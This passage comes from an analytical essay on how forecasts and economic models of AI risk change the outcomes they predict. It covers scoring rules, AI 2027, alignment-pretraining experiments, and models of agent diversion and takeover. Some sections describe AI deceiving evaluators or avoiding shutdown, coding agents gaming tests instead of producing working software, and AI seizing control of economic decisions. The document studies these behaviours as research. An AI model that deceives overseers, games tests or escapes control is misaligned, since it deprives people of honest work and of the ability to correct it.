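Even a forecast that passes all these tests can have the largest possible error. In Perdomo's example, the true chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who publishes 50% half the time and just over 50% the other half is calibrated, but the expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Always publishing 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and always publishing 100% would make it happen 99% of the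 time. The expected squared error would be only 0.01 in either case. If the event is a disaster, these two forecasts score equally well, although the disaster is rare under one and almost certain under the other.

### Forecasts that hide their own mistakes

Forecasters usually find out when they are wrong. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that self-fulfilling forecasts are especially troubling because they produce no such evidence of error. For example, some police departments use software to predict where crime will be high and send extra patrols there. The patrols record more crime, so the prediction appears to be right even if the actual amount of crime is no higher than elsewhere.

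A self-defeating forecast produces a visible error, but forecasters can draw the wrong conclusion from it. A health agency whose warning prevents an epidemic may give a weaker warning next time, just as retraining makes hospital readmission models underestimate risk.

Randomness helps reveal self-fulfilling forecasts, as it does with a model's scores. King and Mertens describe a 1968 experiment at an American elementary school. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked about 20% of the children at random and told teachers that a test predicted unusual intellectual gains for them. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. King and Mertens also cite a later review that warns against overstating the size of such effects. Nobody can run this experiment on forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the evidence about those forecasts has to be more indirect.

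### Scoring rules that reward inaccurate forecasts

Organisations that pay or train forecasters often use a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Squared error is one such rule. Another is the logarithmic score, which developers commonly use to train language models. Reporting what they believe is guaranteed to give forecasters their best expected score only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

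Oesterheld and colleagues studied forecasts that affect the events they predict. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. An honest forecast is therefore accurate if the forecaster understands the situation. They prove that no proper scoring rule always rewards honesty. Even if the world dampens the forecast's effect and only one forecast would be accurate, an inaccurate forecast can score better. If the world's response to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except when it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

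As in the coin example, a forecaster can score better by making the outcome more predictable. The table shows this for squared error, where lower is better. The first row is the earlier example, and the second is an invented self-fulfilling case. The accurate forecast is 40% in both.

| True chance after publishing *p* | Error of the accurate forecast | Best-scoring forecast | True chance after that forecast | Error of the best-scoring forecast |
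|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 − 0.5*p* (self-defeating) | 0.240 | 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.239 |
| 0.2 + 0.5*p* (self-fulfilling) | 0.240 | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |

In the self-defeating case, the forecaster gains a little by exaggerating the danger. In the self-fulfilling case, the forecaster scores best by declaring the event impossible, even though it still has a 20% chance of happening. The false reassurance does reduce the risk from 40% to 20%, but anyone who relies on it will be unprepared for the risk that remains.

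Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast of two outcomes is scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast can be off by up to half the strength of the response, so a response of 0.5 allows an error of up to 25 percentage points. In their simulations, the worst errors reached this limit for response strengths up to 0.5. Substantial errors were also common in simulations with five outcomes and about 950 random responses. The responses were simple linear formulas, so these results show the errors that incentives can cause, not how wrong real forecasters are.

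If there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every such rule, the reward for accuracy varies enormously with the probability. In their example, a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate, and the unavoidable error grows with the forecaster's influence. This is a serious limit for AI risk assessment, where an assessor may want separate probabilities for no incident, a minor one and a catastrophe.

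A better solution is to stop rewarding influence. Repeated retraining does this because it treats outcomes as fixed each time it adjusts the forecast, and it can settle on an accurate forecast, which is performatively stable. A prediction market of many small traders almost does this too, because no trader can move the outcome much. In the bank example, these methods could still lead to a forecast of either 10% or 90%, depending on where they start. Both forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.09, so the score does not favor the one that saves the bank.

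These results assume a forecaster who understands how the public will respond and cares only about the score. Few human forecasters fit that description, but a highly capable AI system that millions of people consult might come closer. Oesterheld and colleagues have in mind "oracle" AI, a proposed design that makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Earlier researchers suggested having the oracle predict what would happen if nobody could read its answer. In the first example, it would answer 60%. People who read that answer would learn how large the risk is if they do nothing, though the figure would be wrong for the world in which they read it.

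### AI 2027 and the fear of a race

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters and AI researchers published in 2025, describes AI development in the United States and China over the following years. In one ending, the race continues and humanity dies out, and in the other, an oversight committee votes to slow down and humanity survives. The group calls it a forecast, not a recommendation.

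Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, thinks that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is counterproductive. In the conversation *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she objected that the scenario *AI 2027* makes its events feel inevitable and gives readers little idea of how to change them. She also thinks people can coordinate better than the scenario implies. According to Huang, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, replied that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted the scenario would have that much influence. He added that policy recommendations would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. Huang answered that he probably underrated his influence and could have waited to publish the scenario and the recommendations together.

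The worry about races is old. Merton described two nations that become convinced war is inevitable. Each responds to the other with "defensive" moves, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps bring it about. A government that believes its rival is racing towards powerful AI has a similar reason to speed up. But a reader frightened by the scenario may instead demand safety rules or an international agreement. Jessica suggests that a forecast does the most good when people's natural response to it, such as writing to their member of Congress, makes the bad outcome less likely.

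A forecast can have both effects at once, and the result then depends on their relative size and speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a dangerous race is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast *p* adds 0.3*p* to that chance because rivals speed up, and subtracts 0.5*p* because the public demands restraint. The forecast that is accurate once published is 33%, so publishing lowers the risk. If rivals respond within months and restraint takes years, the accurate forecast for the early period is 57%, and publishing makes that period more dangerous.

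Nobody has measured either response to *AI 2027*. Huang's evidence that it discourages people comes from a friend in AI safety who found it depressing, and Kokotajlo's doubt about its influence was a guess. Huang and Jessica would like such scenarios to show several possible paths, with the decisions that lead to each. This would give readers who want to prevent a race something to act on, and make the race look less like a certainty that rivals have to prepare for.

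### Judging a warning that was heeded

Suppose a forecaster warns of a 60% chance of disaster, the government acts, and no disaster follows. The forecaster's supporters will credit the warning, and critics will call it a false alarm. The outcome can do little to settle the dispute. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is 60% without action and 20% with it, while a sceptic believes it is 5% either way. An observer who initially thought each equally likely to be right should now give the forecaster a 46% chance of being right, only slightly below the original 50%. If the government had not acted and there had still been no disaster, the figure would be 30%.

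A long record would be more informative. If ten comparable warnings had been heeded and no disaster had followed, the forecaster's chance of being right would fall to 15%. But forecasters of catastrophe rarely have ten comparable cases. An observer can also compare places that acted with places that didn't, or check whether the intermediate steps that the warning predicted occurred. For instance, if a forecaster says that a new AI model will help criminals find software flaws, investigators can look for those flaws even if nobody exploits them.

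Forecasters can make this easier by publishing a separate forecast for each response. In the example of the government with a 50% threshold, no single number is accurate, but "60% if the government does nothing and 20% if it acts" is accurate whatever the government decides. The drawback is that only the forecast for the response the government chooses can be tested. A forecaster who wants the government to act could therefore exaggerate the risk of doing nothing without being found out. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a proposed remedy in which the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but no government would do that when facing a possible catastrophe.

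Forecasters can be tempted to exaggerate even with a single forecast. In the 0.6 − 0.5*p* example, publishing 100% would cut the true chance to 10%, compared with 40% under the accurate forecast. But this works only while people believe the forecaster. If they notice the exaggeration and respond less, later warnings will prevent less harm.

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, missed by the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself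 had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

This record of errors doesn't by itself show that the forecasts changed anything. Low forecasts may have made governments complacent, which let AI advance faster, but simple misjudgement would also explain why the forecasts were low. Company leaders may have come closest because their forecasts attracted the money that made them true. Huang describes this pattern in venture capital, where hype about a product brings in funding that then helps it win the market. But company leaders might also do well because they know their own plans and unreleased models. To show that forecasts changed events, researchers would have to compare similar cases in which a forecast did and didn't reach the people who could act on it.

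### Forecasts for a stated pace of AI progress

Some surveys ask what would happen if AI progressed at a certain pace, not only what will happen. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. The survey described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, which were slow, moderate and rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

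When no scenario was assumed, the median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth, somewhat above the usual official forecasts. Under the rapid scenario, economists forecast 3.5% growth. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% today to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

The survey's participants each had to guess how governments would respond. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and participants were told to consider that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay its use. Economists also gave policy responses as one of their reasons for expecting growth close to past trends. So these are not fixed-world forecasts, but readers can't tell which policy response each forecast is based on, as is also true of the expert estimates in the ransomware model.

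Two economists might both forecast that 55% of adults will be in the workforce. The first expects a large retraining programme to raise the figure from 50%, while the second assumes there will be no programme. If the government reads the forecasts and launches the programme, and it adds five points, the first economist's figure stays at 55% and the second's should rise to 60%. A government that averaged the original forecasts and then added five points for retraining would count part of the benefit twice.

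Karger and colleagues address part of the problem. They separately asked participants how six policies would change growth and participation, both in general and in the rapid scenario, and whether they supported each policy. Among economists, 72% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Readers can use the estimated effects to adjust the forecasts, but each one depends on what the participant already expected governments to do.

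The survey also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Some of that disagreement may be about politics rather than economics. Researchers could separate the two by asking for forecasts under rapid AI progress, first with present laws and then with a specified set of new laws.

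### Text about AI as training data

Forecasts usually change events by changing what people do. A forecast about AI can also affect AI directly, because developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, including stories, research and warnings about AI that deceives people or seizes power. A model might learn from this text how AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way.

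Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this idea. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, used about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per model. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed most discussion of AI with a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the main training data. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents (written by other language models), which made up about 1% of the data. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for the third model, and behaving well for the fourth.

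The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios. Each offered an aligned action, which fits what developers and users want, and a misaligned one, such as deceiving evaluators or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents and tested whether the effects carried over to new situations. The table shows the share of misaligned choices.

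| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the new questions. Adding text about misaligned AI had a small effect that did not carry over. Filtering out discussion of AI also helped, but the blocklist removed neutral and favourable text as well as warnings, so this result doesn't show how much harm the warnings do.

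After pretraining, developers normally use example conversations and ratings of answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The effects weakened during this post-training but did not disappear. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model with added text about aligned AI. The gap between them had shrunk from 36 to 25 percentage points. Surprisingly, the model with extra text about misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. When the team added such text only near the end of pretraining, however, the harm lasted through post-training.

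These models are far smaller than the leading ones. Each was trained only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the smaller gaps. The models chose between two written options, which is much simpler than working as an agent with real tools, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers use. They were also trained on about 2,800 synthetic documents for each matching question, far more attention than any one forecast is likely to get. These documents described AI systems facing a choice and explaining it, so they may partly have taught the models how to answer this kind of question. The results on the new questions are evidence against pure memorisation, but those questions had the same format and dealt with similar dangers.

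The experiment is good evidence that text about AI can affect a small model's choices, but much weaker evidence that published warnings make the most advanced models dangerous. If they do, developers can respond by adding text about aligned AI to the pretraining data, without anyone having to stop publishing warnings. Adding this text only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well after post-training as adding it throughout, and it lowered average scores on ability tests by about two percentage points.

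## Risks that depend on how people and markets respond

People respond to prices, rules and new technology as well as to forecasts. Economists have studied these responses for decades, and some now build models in which the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what firms, workers and governments do. Each of these models holds part of the world fixed, and its results depend on which part.

### The Lucas critique

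In the 1960s many economists believed that governments could choose between lower unemployment and lower inflation, because in past data one had tended to fall when the other rose. The Lucas critique, published by the American economist Robert Lucas in 1976, explains why such a relationship can fail. People's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy leads them to decide differently than they did when the old data was collected.

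Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment is 5% when inflation matches people's expectations and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. If people expect 2% inflation and it reaches 4% one year, unemployment falls to 4%. An analyst concludes that raising inflation by two points lowers unemployment by one point. But if the government then aims for 4% inflation every year, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5%. The analyst's data were accurate, but they showed only the effect of unexpected inflation.

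Economists usually respond to the critique by modelling people's goals and constraints to predict how they would behave under the new policy. This requires knowing those goals and assuming that they stay the same. Some Keynesian economists doubted that changed behaviour explained much of the high unemployment and inflation of the 1970s. They were questioning the size of the response, which is also the weakest point in the case against fixed-world analysis.

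### Endogenous risk in finance

Daníelsson and Shin (2002) distinguish two kinds of financial risk. Exogenous risk comes from shocks outside the financial system, while endogenous risk comes from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies. They argue that endogenous risk does the most damage. Before the 1987 stock market crash, one of their examples, many investors had adopted "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling futures contracts as share prices fell. In *Financial Risk Forecasting Slides 10*, Daníelsson (2025) contrasts this kind of hedge with an umbrella. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make rain more likely, but selling futures can push prices down further if many investors do it at once.

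The same thing can happen when many firms use one risk model. In a hypothetical example, ten funds each hold $100 million of the same bonds. They all use the same model to estimate their loss on a very bad day, and each fund's rules limit its estimated loss to $5 million. At first the estimate is 5% of the holding, so every fund is exactly at its limit. Bad news then raises the estimate to 6.25%, and each fund has to sell $20 million of bonds. These sales lower the price, which raises the estimate again.

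Suppose every dollar of sales by anyone forces each fund to sell another 5 cents' worth. If only one fund used the model, it would sell about $21 million. With ten funds, the feedback gain is 0.5 and each fund sells $40 million. A risk manager who tested the model at a single fund would miss almost half of that fund's sales. An observer might think the funds had become more afraid of risk, although their rules never changed. *Endogenous and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) gives a precise account of this apparent change in attitude.

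Investors' reactions usually cancel out. As the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics points out, the same event may lead some investors to buy an asset and others to sell it. The danger comes when they all act alike. The centre compares this to London's Millennium Bridge, which had to close two days after it opened in 2000. The bridge swayed slightly, pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and their matching steps made it sway more.

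Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, think treating risk as exogenous works for most day-to-day supervision of individual firms, where events are frequent and firms have little strategic effect on each other. But that assumption can seriously mislead an authority that wants to prevent a financial crisis. Data on crises are also scarce, since a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems that trade with each other to face the same runs and multiple equilibria as human traders.

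AI agents may also share a weakness. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses large groups of agents built on the same underlying AI model. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, on average one fails each year, and it is practically impossible for all 100 to fail. If a shared flaw causes all the failures, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together, and adding more agents doesn't reduce that chance. Feedback arises when agents defer to one another, especially if they do so more under stress. A shared flaw alone isn't feedback.

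Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the risk of irreversible harm, so firms should limit their dependence on any single model beforehand. This conclusion depends largely on their starting assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, and their numbers are illustrative.

### AI agents that divert computing capacity

Markets can also restrain harmful behaviour. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks how far they would restrain AI agents whose goals differ from those of their owners. The paper models an economy of many identical firms, and events unfold in this order:

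1. Each firm's AI agent divides a fixed amount of computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. For example, a coding agent might spend capacity on passing tests without writing software that works.
2. The firm hires workers, who use the remaining AI capacity to produce goods.
3. A common loss may then strike the whole economy and destroy part of everyone's income.

The owner knows the agent's goals but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses the amount to divert, *b*, that maximises

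*m* × profit + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

Here *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep after allowing for a possible common loss. The other term is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, where the weight ψ measures how much the score matters to the agent and *b*₀ determines how quickly the rewards of extra diversion diminish.

The probability of a common loss, *q*, rises with the total capacity that all agents divert, *X*:

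*q* = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*).

A larger ξ makes the loss more sensitive to diversion. Pinter has in mind agents whose unauthorised actions damage other firms, or failures that spread through shared systems. If the loss happens, people keep a fraction ρ of their income, so *m* = 1 − *q* + ρ*q*.

Falling wages limit diversion. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees. Because the number of workers is fixed, wages fall until firms hire all of them. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which discourages agents from diverting more. Total output and profits still fall.

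The wage effect can be small because scarcity by itself also makes useful AI more valuable. In a calculation using Pinter's formulas and illustrative numbers, falling wages reduce agents' response to a higher risk of loss by about 2% when diversion is low and by 14% when it is high.

The common loss has the opposite effect. A coding agent can pass a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the firm's income, so a higher risk of disaster makes useful work less rewarding but leaves the score unchanged. Agents then divert more, which makes a disaster even more likely. If the loss reduced both rewards in the same proportion, this feedback would disappear, though diversion would still endanger other firms. Pinter bases the assumption that the score is unaffected on a familiar concern in AI safety, that an agent's rewards may not reflect consequences that matter to people. It is not based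 on measurements of real agents.

### One equilibrium or several

Pinter proves that the model has exactly one equilibrium if the loss probability is fixed. If the probability depends on diversion, the probability that agents expect must match the one that results from their behaviour, and several values may meet this condition. The table applies Pinter's formulas to an illustrative case in which a common loss destroys 99% of income.

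| Loss probability that agents expect | Capacity they divert | Loss probability that this diversion causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 7% |
| 14% | 3% | 14% |
| 50% | 11% | 42% |
| 83% | 35% | 83% |
| 90% | 50% | 92% |
| 99% | 87% | 99% |

An analyst who assumes a fixed loss probability gets a single answer for diversion whatever value they choose, but only 14%, 83% and 99% are consistent with the behaviour they lead to. If agents start out expecting 50% and keep revising their expectations, the probability falls to 14%. If they start at 90%, it rises to 99%. The newspaper's forecasts of a bank run diverge in the same way. Pinter doesn't say how an actual economy would move between equilibria.

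The agents have the same goals and abilities in all three equilibria. So an assessor who tested them one at a time couldn't tell whether the chance of a common loss was 14% or 99%, because the chance depends on what the agents expect of each other.

Pinter measures the feedback by its gain, Γ, which is the product of how fast the expected share of profit falls as diversion rises and how much more agents divert when that share falls. The gain already includes the wage effect. Feedback multiplies a small initial change in diversion by 1/(1 − Γ), the same formula that applies to ransomware gangs. In the example, the gain is about 0.58 at the low-diversion equilibrium, so feedback multiplies the change by 2.4. The gain is about 1.4 at the middle equilibrium, so small departures from that point grow, and about 0.4 at the high-diversion equilibrium.

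The number of equilibria also depends on the agents' goals. When ψ is below about 0.017, agents divert nothing, even though their goals still differ from their owners'. Above about 0.027, only the high-diversion equilibrium exists. Between those values, including at the table's 0.023, the economy can have either low or high diversion. If the economy stays in an equilibrium for as long as that equilibrium exists, a slight worsening of the agents' goals could cause a sudden jump in diversion, and reversing the change might not undo the jump.

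There is certainly only one equilibrium if

ξ(1 − ρ)(*A* + *b*₀) < 4(1 − γ),

where *A* is total AI capacity and γ is the percentage rise in output from 1% more useful AI. The condition holds if diversion has little effect on the loss probability or if the loss is mild. Because *A* is on the left-hand side, an economy that satisfies the condition today might stop satisfying it after years of investment in AI.

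### Whether more AI capacity makes people better off

A firm that buys more AI capacity treats wages and the risk of a common loss as fixed, but when all firms expand, wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable and lead agents to divert more capacity, which also makes a common loss more likely. In one of Pinter's examples, the last unit of capacity that firms buy takes 0.200 from people's welfare and adds back only 0.141. Welfare would be highest with 14% less capacity. Pinter proves that a small coordinated cut in capacity always raises welfare in this one-industry model if agents divert some capacity and the gain is below 1.

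With two industries, more AI can make people better off. If device makers expand, software becomes scarcer relative to devices, so its price rises. Useful work on software becomes more profitable, and agents there divert less. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61% of AI capacity in one industry and 0.25% in the other. Expanding the low-diversion industry reduces total diversion and raises welfare, while expanding the high-diversion industry increases diversion and lowers welfare. A small charge on AI capacity therefore helps if it applies to the high-diversion industry or to both, but does harm if it applies only to the low-diversion industry.

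Welfare can also rise when risk rises. Pinter tried 27 combinations of weights on the agents' scores. Expanding the low-diversion industry raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 of those 25, the gain in production outweighed the added risk. These results depend on how people spend their money. If people can easily replace software with devices, expanding one industry no longer reduces total diversion.

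The economy can also offset part of a safety measure's benefit. In an extension of the model, owners can pay to check their agents' work. If all firms check more, useful production grows and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and brings back some of the diversion. Shifting a little money from AI capacity to checking still raises welfare.

### Parameter values from language models

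Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so Pinter asked four language models to estimate it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7 each gave three assessments of an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. The models estimated how strongly agents would pursue the unauthorised task, how likely a common loss would be if the agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would survive the loss.

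All twelve central assessments imply a single equilibrium. Diversion ranges from 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss ranges from 0.1% to 1.3%. The gain is between 0.004 and 0.019, so feedback multiplies a change in diversion by at most 1.02. If these numbers were right, a fixed-world analysis of diversion would be almost exact.

The language models' estimates are very weak evidence. They are guesses about firms that don't exist, and four models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes. Low diversion was mostly an input, since Pinter used the language models to estimate how much agents would divert if there were no common risk, and used Pinter's own model only to calculate what the risk would add. Pinter also chose several other parameters without using the language models, including how quickly the rewards of diversion diminish.

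The language models' less likely answers are more worrying. Of the 36 scenarios they also described, two imply loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%, though each still has a single equilibrium. Pinter found a combination of values within one assessment's ranges that produces three equilibria, but no language model proposed it. So the exercise mainly shows which quantities researchers need to measure.

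In Pinter's main model, wages, output, diversion, the loss probability and the amount of AI capacity all respond, while the agents' goals, the number of workers, the methods of production and the severity of a loss stay fixed. The model leaves out new laws and decisions to switch off agents after an early accident, which could make it too pessimistic. An extension over many periods adds one stabilising response, in which households invest less in AI after a loss. After a loss of 20% of income, the chance of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%, then rises again as households rebuild.

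### Why richer societies may buy more safety

Over longer periods, people may change how much they spend on preventing catastrophe. Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) each built a model of economic growth in which inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety. Both found that, under fairly standard assumptions, people who become richer accept slower growth in exchange for a better chance of survival (summarised in Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*).

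Extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, while survival preserves everything they have. One common formula sets a person's utility at 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is their consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and at zero if they die. The table compares two ways to help a society that faces a 10% chance of extinction.

| Consumption (multiple of subsistence) | Expected utility at present | If consumption doubles | If the chance of extinction falls to 5% |
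|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.675 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 100 | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.941 |

The poor society gains far more from growth than from safety, the reverse is true for the rich one, and the one in between gains equally from both.

In Aschenbrenner's model, growth also creates danger. The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell use the formula

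hazard rate = δ*C*^ε/*H*^β,

where *C* is consumption, *H* is the stock of safety goods, and δ, ε and β are positive constants. Growth raises the hazard rate at first. Once people are rich enough to invest heavily in safety, the rate falls again. Long-run survival requires it to fall fast enough. A hazard rate that halves every year from 1% adds up to less than 2% over all time, but a constant rate of 0.1% a year makes eventual extinction certain.

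Faster growth can therefore make people safer overall, even if it makes each year more dangerous. Suppose a society will make itself safe once its income doubles (the numbers are again invented). With 2% growth, doubling takes 35 years, and a hazard rate of 1% a year gives a 30% chance of catastrophe before then. With 4% growth, doubling takes just under 18 years. If faster growth raises the hazard rate to 1.5% a year, the chance of catastrophe falls to 23%. If it raises the rate to 2.5%, the chance rises to 36%.

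Clancy finds some support for a shift toward safety in rich countries. Health care's share of spending and of research has grown, and the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. The evidence is only correlational, and its relevance to AI is uncertain. People who buy health care get most of the benefit themselves, whereas preventing a global catastrophe also benefits people who don't pay for it.

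In these models, growth changes both the hazard rate and the amount of safety people buy, but people's preferences and the effectiveness of safety goods stay fixed. The models also assume that people can still decide how much safety to buy.

### If people lose control first

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, question whether people will keep that ability. They consider a future in which an AI system takes over the main economic and political decisions, either because people hand them over to cut costs or because the system pursues its own goals. If this happens before anyone discovers that growth is dangerous, and the system's goals can no longer change, it may never spend as much on safety as people would have wanted. The hazard rate then keeps rising with consumption, and extinction eventually becomes certain. If the system could still correct its goals, Growiec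 and Prettner would expect it to spend on safety much as people would.

Without safety spending, faster growth only brings extinction closer. In one of the milder formulas, the hazard rate is a constant ε times the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at subsistence and grows at a rate *g*, humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is √(π/(2ε*g*)). With ε = 0.001, this is about 177 years at 5% annual growth and 72 years at 30%.

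The objection correctly identifies a missing assumption in the growth models, but it also relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that people lose control permanently and that the AI system either fails to notice the growing danger or does nothing about it. A system that cared about people at all would have a reason to act. Growiec and Prettner offer only illustrative probabilities for these events. In their model, growth after the takeover continues at a constant rate, the hazard rate depends on consumption, and safety spending stays at zero.

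Results of this kind also depend heavily on people's preferences. Growiec and Prettner calculate the largest chance of immediate extinction that a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for 30% annual growth. That chance is 45% if utility equals the logarithm of consumption, but about 0.3% if the benefits of consumption diminish somewhat faster, so that utility can never exceed a fixed limit. A model with the wrong preferences could therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of how much people will spend on safety, even if its hazard rate is correct.

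### Hazard rates and the pace of AI development

Growth models cover decades or centuries, but powerful AI might develop within months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models one AI company over such a period. The company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. The monthly hazard rate is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*),

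where *F* is the capability of the company's best AI model, pace is how much *F* rises per month, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The term *k*(*F*) is the danger of each step towards a stronger one. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so it leaves the total danger from the steps unchanged but adds time with a dangerous model in use. It helps only if the company gains enough safety knowledge in the meantime.

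Gan takes the main numbers from an example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In that example, AI progressing at full speed takes 18 months to go from being able to fully automate software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly all mental work. This period has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Other forecasters put the risk much lower, and Gan presents the results as a scenario, not an estimate.

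Even in this scenario, the danger from the final AI model depends on how much the company knows about safety. With development at full pace and no safety knowledge, the model's hazard rate would be 5.6 a month, which would make catastrophe almost certain within a month. With the safety knowledge the company gains while developing at full pace, the rate is 1.2, or about a 70% chance of catastrophe in a month. If the company first spends a year on safety research and continues it when development resumes, the rate can be 0.049, or about a 5% chance. A test of the model's capabilities would give the same result in all three cases.

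Whether a pause reduces risk also depends on when it starts. Gan bases the productivity of safety research on another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect. Waiting adds very little risk at that point because the first model is fairly safe, and a year of research reduces all later hazard rates by 64%. After about month 16, a pause at the usual level of safety research increases the risk, because the model already in use is dangerous and little development remains.

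Governments might promise to keep the hazard rate below a ceiling and, so that a rival can't overtake, to delay AI development by no more than a year. Gan shows that whether they can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. To meet a ceiling of 0.049 a month, the company has to halve the danger of the final model almost six times. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17 of the company's 30 months, even if all computing power goes to safety research. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

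In Gan's model it is best to do safety work early, while in the growth models people spend more on safety later, as they become richer. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), traces the difference to three assumptions in Gan's model. The danger ends when the development period does, lost services are limited and count equally at every date, and safety research depends on its share of computing power rather than the amount. Waiting to become richer therefore brings less benefit, and knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come.

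In the model of ceilings and deadlines, capability, pace, safety knowledge and the hazard rate all depend on how the company divides its computing power. The company in the model always follows the rules, and its rival never reacts. A real rival might speed up when it sees a chance to catch up, leaving less time for safety research, or it might agree to slow down too, leaving more.

The most doubtful assumption may be that total computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does. Gan's safest detailed plan, which reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, gives customers no service for 30 months. The company would have to increase its computing power 32-fold in that time without any income from them. If investors refused to pay for this, development would take longer and the company could miss the deadline.

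## Measuring added risk when the point of comparison moves

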